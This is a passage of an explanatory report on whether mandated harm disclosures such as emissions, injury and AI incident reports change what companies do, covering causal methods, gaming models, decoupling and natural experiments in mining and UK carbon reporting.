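# Do mandated nonfinancial harm metrics change what AI companies do?

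## What harm metrics are and how a change in conduct is recognised

Governments in many countries require companies to publish figures on the harm they do to people and the environment, such as tonnes of greenhouse gas emitted or the number of workers injured. Since 2026 some AI developers have also had to report serious safety incidents, though to a public authority rather than to the public. A nonfinancial harm metric is a reported figure for any of these kinds of harm. Lawmakers often hope that mandatory reporting will lead companies to do less harm, but a company can also lower its reported figures by counting differently.

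A company can change how it counts harm without committing fraud. In July 2026 the EU revised its reporting standards. According to the memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), companies may now base their greenhouse gas figures on either the operations they control financially or those they control operationally. If a company runs a refinery for a partner that holds financial control, it must count the refinery's emissions under the operational option but can leave them out under the financial one, although the refinery emits the same amount either way. The revision also limits reports of discrimination and human rights incidents to "substantiated verified" ones. There is a decent case for each of these rules, but each also gives a company a way to report a lower figure without benefiting anyone.

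The number of incidents a company reports is the number that occurred, times the share its monitoring detects (its detection coverage), times the share of detected incidents it classifies as reportable. If 100 incidents occur, detection coverage is 40% and the company classifies half of the detected incidents as reportable, it publishes 20. It can get that figure down to 10 by halving the incidents, halving its detection coverage, or narrowing its definition of a reportable incident. If it halves the incidents and doubles its detection coverage, it still publishes 20, and readers don't see that harm fell by half.

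A real effect is a change in what a company does, such as fewer injuries. A reporting effect is a change in the published figures or text without a matching change in conduct. Much of the research concerns reporting effects. Papafloratos and Pantazi (2025), in *A Systematic Review of the Effects of Mandatory Corporate Sustainability Reporting*, sorted 171 journal articles by subject and put 79 of them in the group about the length, quality, credibility and comparability of the reports.

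AI companies have recently come under reporting requirements too. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which state law defines by a computing threshold) to report legally defined "critical safety incidents" to the authorities. The EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. Because these laws are new, most of what we know about their likely effect comes from older mandates on mines, factories and listed companies.

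### What a company must report

Companies publish many harm metrics in their environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2019), in *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, define such reporting broadly, to include a company's policies and risks as well as its measurable impacts. They say it is harder to standardise than financial accounts because the topics differ between industries, the units are rarely money, and a measure may only loosely reflect what people care about. Injuries, for example, are an imperfect proxy for worker safety, since a dangerous site can have few injuries in a given year by chance.

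A test of materiality determines which harms enter a report. Accountants call information material if it is important enough to disclose. Under financial materiality, a company need disclose only what matters to its investors. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees a set of international reporting standards, treats information as material if omitting it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the company's financial reports. Under impact materiality, a company must disclose significant harm to others even if that harm costs the company nothing. EU law applies both tests together, an approach called double materiality. The revised text of the EU standards appears in *2026 Revised ESRS* (2026) by EFRAG, the body that advises the European Commission on them. Under this text, a company judges the severity of a harm by its scale (how serious it is), its scope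 (how widespread it is) and its irremediable character (whether anyone can put it right). Any one of the three can make a harm severe. For harm that has not yet happened, the company also considers likelihood.

Suppose a company's factory poisons a river in a country where courts are weak, and no customer knows the factory's name. The company expects no fine and no lost sales, so it may have nothing to disclose under financial materiality, though it plainly does under impact materiality. A rule written only for investors therefore tends to miss the harms that cost a company least, which it also has the least reason to reduce on its own.

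That objection is a bit weaker than it looks, because anybody can read a public disclosure. Bolton, Ma and colleagues (2025), five economists writing for the IFRS Foundation, argue that even standards written for investors can have real effects, since competitors, customers and campaigners can use the same figures. They still expect double materiality to have a wider range of real effects, both intended and unintended. A harm that initially fails the financial test can also come to meet it. If publicity about the river drives customers away, the harm becomes financially material, and a mandate meant to change conduct works largely by making harms financially material in this way.

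Laws also differ in the form of information they require. Some require a number. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, for instance, has since 2010 required thousands of industrial facilities to report their emissions. Numbers can be compared across companies and years if everyone counts the same way.

Other mandates ask for a narrative. The EU's 2014 directive on non-financial reporting, for example, required large companies to describe their environmental and social impacts. A narrative can cover harms that nobody knows how to count, but it also lets companies say very little. Christensen and colleagues cite a US standard-setter's estimate that about half of the companies registered with the US securities regulator give fairly generic or boilerplate sustainability information in their filings. The EU's 2026 revision prioritises numbers over narrative text where possible.

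A company files an incident report after a particular event, usually within a deadline. For example, a US-listed mine owner must notify investors within days when a government inspector issues an order over imminent danger. The weakness of incident reporting is that a company that files no reports may have had no incidents, failed to find them, or decided that they fell below the reporting threshold.

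Finally, a law may require only a description of procedures. California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do to keep forced labour out of their supply chains. A company that does little can comply by saying so. One study in Papafloratos and Pantazi's review found that compliance with the act was high but symbolic rather than substantive. Researchers use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policies or reports and its practice. Descriptions of procedures are especially open to decoupling because they are separate from the practice they describe.

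Assurance, a check of reported information by someone who did not produce it, addresses part of the problem. An outside checker can confirm that a company applied its chosen boundary correctly and added up its emissions, but may have no mandate to ask whether the boundary leaves out the most polluting plant. Wide use of a figure also doesn't show that anyone has checked it. Bolton and colleagues describe research in which commercial data providers agreed closely on companies' reported direct emissions, apparently because they all accepted the companies' numbers without checking them.

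### From mandate to conduct

EFRAG writes that the EU standards "do not mandate behaviour" outside reporting itself, so any effect on conduct has to be indirect. It depends on five conditions: the company measures the harm, it publishes the result, someone outside notices, someone can penalise the company, and a manager who faces or expects that penalty decides differently. If each condition held in four cases out of five, independently of the rest, all five would hold in about one case out of three.

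Evidence for the first link, measurement, has to come from comparing the company's own count of harms with someone else's, such as an inspector's or a hospital's. Without that comparison, a low count could mean either that the company causes little harm or that it misses the harm it causes. The law may not require thorough measurement, since under the EU standards a company need not search exhaustively for information when it identifies its material impacts. Companies may also collect whatever data is easiest to get. *The Transparency Trap*, an article on human rights reporting, makes this complaint about the metrics in current standards.

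To check whether companies disclose what they should, a researcher needs an independent record of what there was to disclose. In one study reviewed by Christensen and colleagues, Peters and Romi compared the US Environmental Protection Agency's records of the monetary sanctions it imposed with companies' filings, since securities rules require companies to disclose such sanctions to investors. They found a non-compliance rate of 72%. Another study in the review found that companies disclosed on average only 18% of the items in a set of industry reporting standards. This is weaker evidence of withholding, because the standards were voluntary and some of the missing items may not have mattered for the company.

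Download logs, news coverage and complaints are evidence that people have noticed a disclosure. Christensen and colleagues report that financial institutions accounted for about half of the downloads of US mine-safety filings, and news media for about 26%. Bartosch, Avetisyan and Thompson, in *Government Orchestration at Play*, found that stakeholders made more accusations against companies under the EU's 2014 directive. An accusation is better evidence than a download because it shows that someone was prepared to act, not only that they opened a file.

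The person who notices also needs some power over the company. A customer can leave, a lender can charge more and a regulator can investigate, but a villager downstream may be able to do none of these. Evidence for this link is a loss that follows from the information. When a ratings provider extended its ESG ratings to smaller American companies, newly rated suppliers with low scores lost corporate customers and contracts, according to a study that Christensen and colleagues cite. The ratings came from a private firm and no mandate was involved, so the study supports only this link. Christensen and colleagues also doubt that ordinary consumers can weigh one pollutant against another well enough to punish companies in proportion to the harm. ECGI's *What to expect from sustainability disclosures*, a review of a lecture that Leuz gave in June 2025, concludes more generally that even the best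 data cannot force a shift while incentives stay the same.

The last link is the hardest to observe. A dated internal record, such as minutes or a revised budget, would settle it by showing that someone with authority received the figure and then departed from the earlier plan, but outsiders seldom see such records.

A transparency rule can change a company's conduct even if outsiders never react. Hummel, in *Corporate Sustainability Reporting and the Cost of Green Compliance*, describes two routes from such a rule to a company's actions. In one, outsiders react to the disclosures and the company responds. In the other, the rule makes the company collect information that its managers did not have, and they act on it. Managers may also learn from competitors' published figures that their own plant is unusually dirty, and companies may change their conduct because they expect a reaction. So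 the absence of boycotts or lost contracts does not show that a mandate failed.

### Difference-in-differences

Because the middle of the chain is so hard to observe, many studies skip to the end and test whether harm fell at the companies under the law. The obvious method is to compare harm before and after the law. Suppose that the emissions of companies covered by a new reporting law average 100 units before it and 85 after. The fall of 15 may not be due to the law, since emissions would also have fallen if gas had become cheaper than coal in those years or a recession had idled factories.

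Comparing companies that publish with companies that don't, at a single point in time, is no better as evidence of a change in conduct. Bolton and colleagues discuss a finding that companies which voluntarily disclosed their emissions emitted 21% less the following year than companies which did not. They attribute this mostly to selection, since cleaner companies are more willing to disclose.

Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons by comparing the change in companies covered by a law with the change in similar companies not covered. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning a way to look for causes without random assignment. The basic version has two groups and two periods (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2025, *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*). In the invented example,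 suppose emissions at uncovered companies went from 100 to 93.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| Uncovered companies | 100 | 93 | −7 |
| Difference | | | −8 |

The uncovered companies show that cheap gas and the recession alone would have caused 7 units of the 15-unit fall. The estimated effect of the law is the remaining fall of 8 units.

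The comparison depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which means that without the law, the covered companies' emissions would have changed on average by the same amount as the uncovered companies' did. The two groups can start at different levels. Researchers cannot test this assumption directly because they never observe what the covered companies would have emitted without the law, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains. They usually check whether the two groups' emissions moved together in earlier years. This is sensible, but *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) points out that parallel earlier trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends plotting the earlier trends, asking whether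 the check had enough statistical power to detect a serious violation, and reporting how much the result would change if the assumption were somewhat wrong.

When the groups differ in size, the estimated effect can also depend on whether changes are compared in units or percentages. The groups often do differ, since reporting laws tend to cover large companies first. Suppose emissions fall from 200 to 188 at the covered companies and again from 100 to 93 at the uncovered ones. If both groups would have fallen by the same number of units without the law, the covered companies would have reached 193, so the law cut emissions by 5. If both would have fallen by the same percentage, the covered companies would have reached 186, so the law raised emissions by 2. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) makes the general point that trends that are parallel on one scale are typically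 not parallel on another, and that in most applications the estimate depends on the choice of scale.

Even if trends are parallel until a law takes effect, another change at the same time may cause what looks like the law's effect. Bolton and colleagues give an example from financial accounting, where shares became easier to trade after the adoption of international accounting standards. At first the standards seemed to be the cause. A later study found the gains mainly in five EU countries that had strengthened enforcement of reporting rules at the same time, and little sign of a benefit where enforcement had not changed.

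The law can also affect the comparison group. One way is leakage, the movement of harm to a plant, supplier or activity that the metric does not cover. A variant of the first example has two groups of equal size, both of which would have ended at 93 without the law. The law's only effect is that covered companies sell uncovered ones plants that emit 4 units, so the covered group ends at 89 and the uncovered group at 97. Difference-in-differences again gives a fall of 8, although the law has not changed total emissions. If uncovered companies clean up too, perhaps because they expect to come under the law next, the method instead understates the effect.

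A study also needs a measure of harm that does not come from the mandated reports. If covered companies start counting harm differently and the researcher uses their counts, the researcher will mistake a change in reporting for a change in harm. And if the figures exist only because of the law, they won't cover earlier years or companies outside the law. A study of injuries is more reliable if it uses hospital or compensation records that cover companies inside and outside the law and go back to before it took effect.

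## Theory: why a published number might change conduct or be gamed

A difference-in-differences study can show that harm fell after a reporting law without showing why. The reason matters to anyone who wants to copy the law. If injuries fell because customers switched to competitors, the same law will do little to a company that has none. If they fell because managers saw their own figures for the first time, publication may have been unnecessary. A published figure could plausibly change conduct in five ways, each of which would show up differently in the data.

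### Five routes from publication to conduct

Investors who learn that a company pollutes heavily may expect fines, lawsuits or lost sales, and pay less for its shares. Managers who care about the share price then have a reason to pollute less. If disclosure works this way, share prices should move when the figures are first published, conduct should change most at companies whose figures are worse than investors expected, and harms that cost the company nothing should not fall.

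*Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang, 2025) models this last limit. In the model, a company's emissions cause losses for the company itself, for example when climate policy tightens, and also add to floods and storms that damage every company. Suppose there are ten companies, and each unit of output brings in 1 and causes one unit of emissions. Each unit of emissions costs the emitter 0.1 through policy and costs all ten companies, including the emitter, 0.05 each through the weather. The total cost is 0.6, of which the emitter bears 0.15. Even if investors see every company's emissions perfectly, they mark down a company's shares only for the 0.15 it bears, so companies produce about twice as much as would be best for the ten together.

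Customers, staff and neighbours can put pressure on a company directly. Since 1997 restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in their windows. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) cites research in which restaurants with high grades gained revenue, C-graded ones lost it, hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. The same research found that inspectors began to distort the grades, according to *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014). If pressure from these groups changes conduct, the company should lose sales or staff first, and the change should be larger where people have alternatives. US rules that make employers label hazardous substances had little impact, Fung and colleagues say, partly because workers have few alternative jobs and little power over conditions.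 A chemical plant also loses no money when a family moves away from it.

Managers may also compare their figures with those of their peers. Companies that turn out to be worse than their competitors should then improve most, while those that turn out to be better may relax. But a company that has had an unusually bad year will tend to have a better one next even if nothing is published, so a researcher testing this prediction needs to compare such companies with equally bad ones that the law doesn't cover. The format of the figures probably matters too. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study of the *US News* university rankings, which for some years listed the top 25 in order and the next 25 alphabetically, with each university's rank printed beside its name. A change in rank had a measurable effect for the second group only after the magazine sorted the whole list by rank.

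A company may improve its conduct because it fears that bad figures will lead to regulation. In that case conduct could change before publication, and it should slip back when the threat recedes. There is some evidence for both predictions. Fung and colleagues note that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public release of their figures. The promise does not show that they made the cuts, however, and they may have feared their customers as much as Congress. Mahieux and colleagues cite a study in which polluting US companies increased their emissions after the country's sudden withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article based on case studies, concludes that persuasion and market pressure do not drive changes in environmental behaviour, and that disclosure rules which work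 through legal mechanisms show the most promise.

Finally, if managers learn from the figures that the law makes them collect, companies that had not measured the harm before should improve, even if the report stays confidential. Such improvement would suggest that AI incident reports might change conduct even though they go only to the authorities.

### The action cycle

The best-known general account of when disclosure works focuses on pressure from users. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) examines eight policies and argues that disclosure is effective only when the information becomes "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both its users and the organisations that disclose it. Once a company has published the information, users must notice it, weigh it and act differently, and the company must then notice, weigh and respond to what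 they did. In a 2004 paper, the same four researchers call this sequence the action cycle.

Users are likely to build a figure into their decisions if it helps them get something they want, reaches them when and where they decide, and makes sense to them. A hygiene grade on a restaurant door meets all three conditions. Public reports of medical errors meet them much less well. Patients often can't choose their hospital, most who can choose rely on their doctor's advice, and it can take an expert to tell an error from bad luck.

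The company has to care about the users' reaction, read it correctly and be able to respond. A car maker whose rollover-prone model sells badly may need three or four years to redesign it. A chemical company may cut the wrong emissions because it doesn't realise that its neighbours are worried mainly about carcinogens.

Fung and colleagues also distinguish policies that change behaviour from policies that achieve their aims. If shoppers use a nutrition label to pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the label has changed their behaviour without protecting their heart health. Manufacturers cut their overall toxic releases after they had to publish them, but some may have switched to unlisted, possibly more toxic chemicals, and others changed only their estimating methods or definitions. Evidence that a mandate changed conduct therefore doesn't show that it reduced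 harm.

The account has two weaknesses. Fung and colleagues chose policies that were mature, strongly mandated and well researched, which leaves out policies that faded early. Companies also don't always wait for users to act, as the manufacturers' early promises show. Loewenstein and colleagues collect cases in which companies changed although their customers barely reacted. They call this the "telltale heart effect", after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. One example compares the menus of five fast-food chains in places that required calorie labels with those of four chains elsewhere. The chains under the rule added healthier main dishes, though most studies find that calorie labels have little or no effect on diners. But the change in the average calorie content of main dishes didn't differ between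 the two groups, so it isn't clear that anyone ate better. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that sellers overestimate how closely the public is watching, and they ask whether the effect will last once sellers realize this.

### The case that mandated disclosure usually fails

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, are much more pessimistic. They reviewed research on loan terms, consent to medical treatment, contract small print and several other fields, and concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". For a disclosure to work, lawmakers must pick the right information, companies must assemble it and present it usefully, and readers must find it, understand it and apply it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think all of this rarely happens. They also doubt that people want to make the decisions that disclosure is meant to inform.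 When researchers asked patients to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they wanted information and how much they wanted to make their own medical decisions, the average answers were 80 and 33 respectively.

Most of this evidence concerns standard forms that a company gives to an individual facing a difficult choice. In *TMI?*, a review of the book that grew out of the article, Bubb (2015) finds the critique convincing for disclosures meant to support careful deliberation, but not for those meant simply to push behaviour in some direction. He wants researchers to test each kind of disclosure instead of presuming for or against all of them. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, another reply, similarly argues that the right test of a disclosure depends on its aim. The European Accounting Association describes several recent reporting rules as attempts to change what companies do, not only to make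 them more transparent. The number of people who understood the report would be an unfair test of such a rule.

Harm metrics also have different readers from loan agreements, which borrowers sign without reading. Analysts, journalists and regulators read company reports as part of their jobs. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that mandates help such watchdogs, because they can get information anyway and often rely on their own tests. That argument is reasonable for consumer products such as toasters, but much less convincing for injuries inside a factory, which no outsider can count by testing the product.

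Other parts of their case do apply here. Reporting has fixed costs, which are a greater burden for small companies. Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure rule may feel they have dealt with the problem and never pass a limit or a ban. A company that has made the required disclosure may also feel entitled to behave worse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest did better, and the people they advised did worse, when the advisers disclosed it. Whether managers react the same way after publishing an injury rate is unknown.

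### A model of real and cosmetic effort

All of these routes depend on a figure that the company itself produces. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) is economists' standard treatment of the resulting problem. Its leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Teachers paid this way may work harder, but they may also drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing. The paper also mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave her classes answers to questions on the statewide test to improve her own rating.

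A small model derived from theirs separates real from cosmetic improvement. A company can make real effort *e*, such as fitting guards to its machines, or cosmetic effort *g*, such as finding reasons not to record an injury. One unit of either improves the published figure by one unit, and outsiders can't tell which is which. They reward the company by *r* for each unit of reported improvement, whether through the share price, sales or a regulator's goodwill. Real effort costs the company *ae*²/2 and cosmetic effort costs *bg*²/2, so every further unit costs more than the one before. The company chooses *e* and *g* to maximise

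*r*(*e* + *g*) − *ae*²/2 − *bg*²/2.

When real effort is *e*, a little more costs *ae* per unit and earns *r*, so the company stops at *e* = *r*/*a*. By the same reasoning, it stops at *g* = *r*/*b*. The real share of the reported improvement, *e*/(*e* + *g*), is therefore *b*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose *r* = 4, *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, so cosmetic effort can easily inflate the figures. The company reports a gain of 5, of which 1 is real. It spends 2 on safety and 8 on appearances. If auditors then make the figures harder to inflate, raising *b* to 16, the reported gain drops to 1.25, and the real gain is still 1.

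| | *r* | *b* | Reported gain | Real gain | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak audit | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Strict audit | 4 | 16 | 1.25 | 1 | 80% |
| Weak audit, doubled consequences | 8 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Strict audit, doubled consequences | 8 | 16 | 2.5 | 2 | 80% |

Assurance makes the published figure more accurate, but it needs consequences to change conduct. If *r* is zero, even a perfectly audited figure does not make the company less dangerous, unless its managers learn something from it. Larger consequences reduce harm, but without a strict audit they produce four units of cosmetic improvement for each real one. Anyone who watched only the published figure would wrongly conclude that the strict audit had failed badly. Cheaper safety technology would also help, since halving *a* doubles real effort.

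Audits leave real effort unchanged only because the model assumes that the two kinds of effort have separate costs, so spending less on appearances doesn't lower the cost of safety. In practice the same few people may do both jobs, and time they spend reclassifying injuries is time taken from preventing them. Adding a term 0.5*eg* to the company's costs captures this. Real effort is then only 0.53 under the weak audit and 0.97 under the strict one. Audits now change conduct, but however strict they get, they can't push real effort above 1 while *r* stays at 4.

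The model also holds *r* fixed. But readers who suspect that four fifths of a reported gain is cosmetic will probably discount it, and they may react more strongly if an audit restores their trust. The audit would then raise *r* indirectly. We can't determine the size of this effect from theory, and randomised experiments on auditors are a better guide.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on the extreme case in which only total effort matters, so all attention given to one task is taken from another. If a company must count injuries but not slow-developing illnesses, stronger pressure over injuries may draw its safety staff away from the illnesses. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an unmeasured task is important enough, it can be best not to reward the measured one at all. They also suggest the less drastic remedy of giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest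 to another.

The model illustrates Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose two companies both face *r* = 4. The first has *a* = 4 and *b* = 16, and reports a gain of 1.25, of which 1 is real. The second finds safety twice as hard to improve and manipulation very easy (*a* = 8, *b* = 1), and reports a gain of 4.5, of which 0.5 is real. A league table would put the second company far ahead, although it has done half as much for its workers. Comparison with peers can therefore mislead unless manipulation is about equally hard for everyone. The distortion shrinks as *b* rises, so the law isn't a reason to give up on numbers.

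### Leakage

A company can improve its figure without manipulation through leakage, which means shifting emissions to places where they are measured less well. In the model of Mahieux and colleagues, companies split production between their own plants and a foreign supplier, and the home regulator can't require precise measurement of the supplier's emissions. Making more in one place raises the cost of an extra unit in the other. When investors get a more precise figure for a company's own emissions, the company makes less at home, which makes buying abroad cheaper, so it buys more there.

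How much leaks depends on how easily companies can replace their own production with outsourced production, which the model represents as a number between 0 and 1. This example sets that number at 0.5, keeps the ten companies and the losses used earlier, and assumes that nobody measures the supplier. If the regulator goes from not measuring the companies' own emissions to measuring them perfectly, each company's output at home falls from 0.67 to 0.47, while its outsourced output rises from 0.67 to 0.77. Its own emissions fall by 0.20 but the total falls by only 0.10, so half of the cut leaks. The model assumes that the supplier emits no more per unit than the companies do. If it emitted more than twice as much, total emissions would rise.

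Making companies report their suppliers' emissions too reduces outsourcing, but it also brings some production back to the companies' own plants, which Mahieux and colleagues call reverse leakage. They conclude that regulators should improve the measurement of companies' own emissions and their suppliers' emissions together, and they caution rich countries against tightening their own rules while data from the rest of the supply chain stays poor.

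I would not read that caution as a general argument for vague figures.

With the numbers above, the best policy in the model is still to measure the companies' own emissions as precisely as possible. Less precise measurement is better only when more than three quarters of the cut would leak. The model assumes that investors care only about money and managers only about the near-term share price, so it fits rules based on financial materiality better than those based on impact. Studies of US power plants have tested whether companies really shift pollution in this way.

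### Decoupling

In the models so far, a company games its figures because it calculates that it will benefit. Sociologists explain the gap between reports and practice differently. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many of their formal policies and procedures because society expects respectable organisations to have them. Following these rules strictly would often interfere with the work, so organisations keep the rules separate from the work and avoid checking closely whether the two match. Meyer and Rowan called this "decoupling". On this view, a reporting mandate could lead every company to set up a sustainability committee and publish a polished report without changing how it operates.

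A company's practice can diverge from its policy without anyone intending it. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies. They found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local managers responded without coordination across the company, their response was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A penalty for deception may deter managers who are deliberately deceptive, but it won't help those who can't agree on what the policy requires.

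In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that it has become more common, and more consequential, for organisations to carry out policies that don't achieve their purpose. They call this means–ends decoupling, as opposed to the older policy–practice kind, in which organisations don't do what their policies say. Suppose a company promises safety training for all its machine operators. It would show policy–practice decoupling if the training never took place, and means–ends decoupling if every operator attended but injuries didn't fall because worn-out machinery was causing them.

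Such a company isn't cheating, and an auditor would find its attendance lists in order. It may even be worse off than if it had ignored its own policy. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to grow more complex, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their core goals. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) therefore urges researchers to study how companies' social and environmental activities affect the world, as well as whether companies carry them out. A law that only requires companies to describe their procedures can't reveal the problem, but also requiring an injury count would, provided that the company counts honestly.

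## Natural experiments with narrow, countable harms

The best data on whether companies respond to a published figure with real effort, cosmetic effort or leakage come from laws about harms that are fairly easy to count, such as injuries in mines or carbon dioxide from power stations. Government agencies often already kept their own records of these harms, so researchers don't have to rely on the mandated reports. The main studies with a percentage estimate find that harm fell by 7% to 16% at the companies or plants under the law. One of them, on American power plants, also found no fall across everything the same companies owned.

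### Mine safety and workplace inspections

The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law passed in 2010, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to list their safety citations and injuries in their quarterly and annual financial reports. They must also file a notice of each imminent danger order. All of this information was already public, because mine operators send their safety data to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, which posts it online.

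*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners are subject to the Dodd-Frank disclosure rule with mines whose owners aren't. Citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% in the first group relative to the second, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where three of the four researchers worked.

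Both groups kept sending the same data to the same agency, so the comparison isolates the effect of where the figures appear. Managers had already been compiling these figures, so they learned nothing new about their own mines. A determined investor could have found the figures too, and the rule only put them where investors were already looking. In the model of real and cosmetic effort, the law raised *r*, the reward for a better figure, without making either kind of effort easier or harder.

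Investors' reactions fit this explanation. When a safety problem appeared in an SEC filing as well as on the agency's website, the median share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when it appeared on the website alone. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much after an imminent danger order if the company had filed a notice with the SEC. Managers of socially responsible funds reacted especially strongly.

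The rule changed how the data were grouped as well as where they appeared. Grewal, in *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, points out that the agency's website listed the data by mine, while financial reports give them by company. Anyone who wanted a company's overall record from the website had to find out which mines it owned and add up their figures. Some of the effect may therefore come from having company totals rather than from the more prominent location. Either way, lawmakers shouldn't expect the same result from a database that few people visit and fewer can use.

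Citations from government inspectors fell by nearly as much as recorded injuries, which suggests that the mines did become safer. The injury data alone are weaker evidence because they come from the operators, who may have grown reluctant to record injuries once investors were reading about them. Labour productivity at the covered mines also fell by 0.9% relative to the others, which means about nine extra hours of work per thousand for the same output. Under-reporting injuries wouldn't normally slow production, but stopping a conveyor belt to repair it would. The lost productivity is therefore some of the best evidence in this literature that companies made costly changes and not just cosmetic ones.

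Publicity about one workplace can also change what happens at others. In 2009 the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration began to issue press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a set amount. *Regulation by Shaming* (Matthew Johnson, 2020) uses that cutoff, because employers fined slightly above it should on average be much like those fined slightly below it, except that they get a press release. Johnson found that after a press release, other workplaces complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Employers seem to have feared costly reactions from their own workers.

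This is strong evidence that publicity deters, but only indirect evidence about mandatory reporting. A company that writes its own report can make it look better by counting differently, which employers couldn't do here because the regulator wrote the press releases after its own inspections.

### The UK's 2013 carbon rule

Since 2013 the UK has required listed companies incorporated there to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The figures cover direct emissions, such as those from a company's own furnaces, and the indirect emissions from the energy it buys. Companies must also give a ratio, such as emissions per pound of sales. The rule doesn't prescribe a method of calculation or require companies to cut their emissions.

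Three teams have estimated the mandate's effect on emissions, though they did not measure the same emissions. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, found a fall of about 8%. Grewal found 11.8%, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, found about 16%.

| Study | Whose emissions | Who produced the figures | Estimated fall |
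|---|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues | Plants in the EU's carbon market | Plant operators, with outside verification | 8% |
| Grewal | Companies that already disclosed voluntarily | The companies themselves | 11.8% |
| Jouvenot and Krueger | Listed companies | The companies and commercial data providers | 16% |

Downar and colleagues used the public register of the EU's carbon market, which lists verified annual emissions for each plant in the scheme, such as a power station or a steel mill. They traced the plants to their owners over a ten-year period around 2013. They then compared plants in the UK and elsewhere in Europe that belonged to UK-incorporated listed companies with plants that belonged to companies listed in other EU countries.

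Changes in how companies report emissions are least likely to distort verified data. Suppose a company cuts its emissions from 100 to 92 and also stops counting a joint venture that emits 8. Its annual report shows a fall of 16%, but the register still includes the joint venture's plant and shows a fall of 8%. Such changes in counting could explain part of the gap between the estimates, as could differences in what the studies cover. The register contains only European plants in the carbon market, while a company's own figure may include its lorries, offices and Asian factories, where emissions may have been easier to cut. Grewal tested whether changes in reporting could account for the 11.8% and concluded that they could not.

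Grewal compared UK companies that had already been disclosing voluntarily with foreign companies that had been doing the same, so the result applies only to companies that were already willing to publish. A comparison between countries also picks up the effects of other national policies, such as the Carbon Price Floor, which set a minimum carbon price for British power stations and also took effect in 2013. To address this, Grewal left out companies that such policies might have affected and ran a second comparison with privately owned UK companies, which the reporting rule doesn't cover, and the results were similar.

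No comparison group can separate the effect of reporting carbon emissions from the effect of the rest of the reform, because the same regulations also made listed companies report on other environmental matters, human rights and the diversity of their managers. Downar and colleagues find no sign that these other requirements distort their result, but they can't rule out that the broader environmental reporting contributed to the fall in emissions.

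An earlier estimate by Downar and colleagues is a further reason for caution. Their 2020 draft, which had the same title, put the fall in emissions at 14–18%, depending on the specification, and reported that production costs rose by 9% and sales by almost as much. The journal version a year later put the fall at 8% and found only small, statistically insignificant changes in costs and sales. This one team's estimates for the same law span the full range of the three teams' estimates. The 8% is the best of these figures because it passed review and is based on verified data, but it could easily be off by several percentage points.

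It is still surprising that the rule had any effect, because the plants' emissions were already public in the register. More than two thirds of the affected companies in the sample also reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme that many investors use. As with the mines, the rule mostly totalled existing figures and put them in a document that more people read. Downar and colleagues compare this to a pillory. They also found that companies with many plants, several lines of business or a large share of emissions abroad cut their emissions more slowly. A single total may be a less useful management target for such companies, or their managers may have more places to look for cuts.

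Gross margins at the affected companies didn't change significantly. That suggests the emissions cuts were fairly cheap, at least for companies that had put them off until they came under scrutiny. But Jouvenot and Krueger conclude that companies made the cuts through costly operational changes, partly because the rule led them to expect high emissions to cost more in future.

### Measurement without publication

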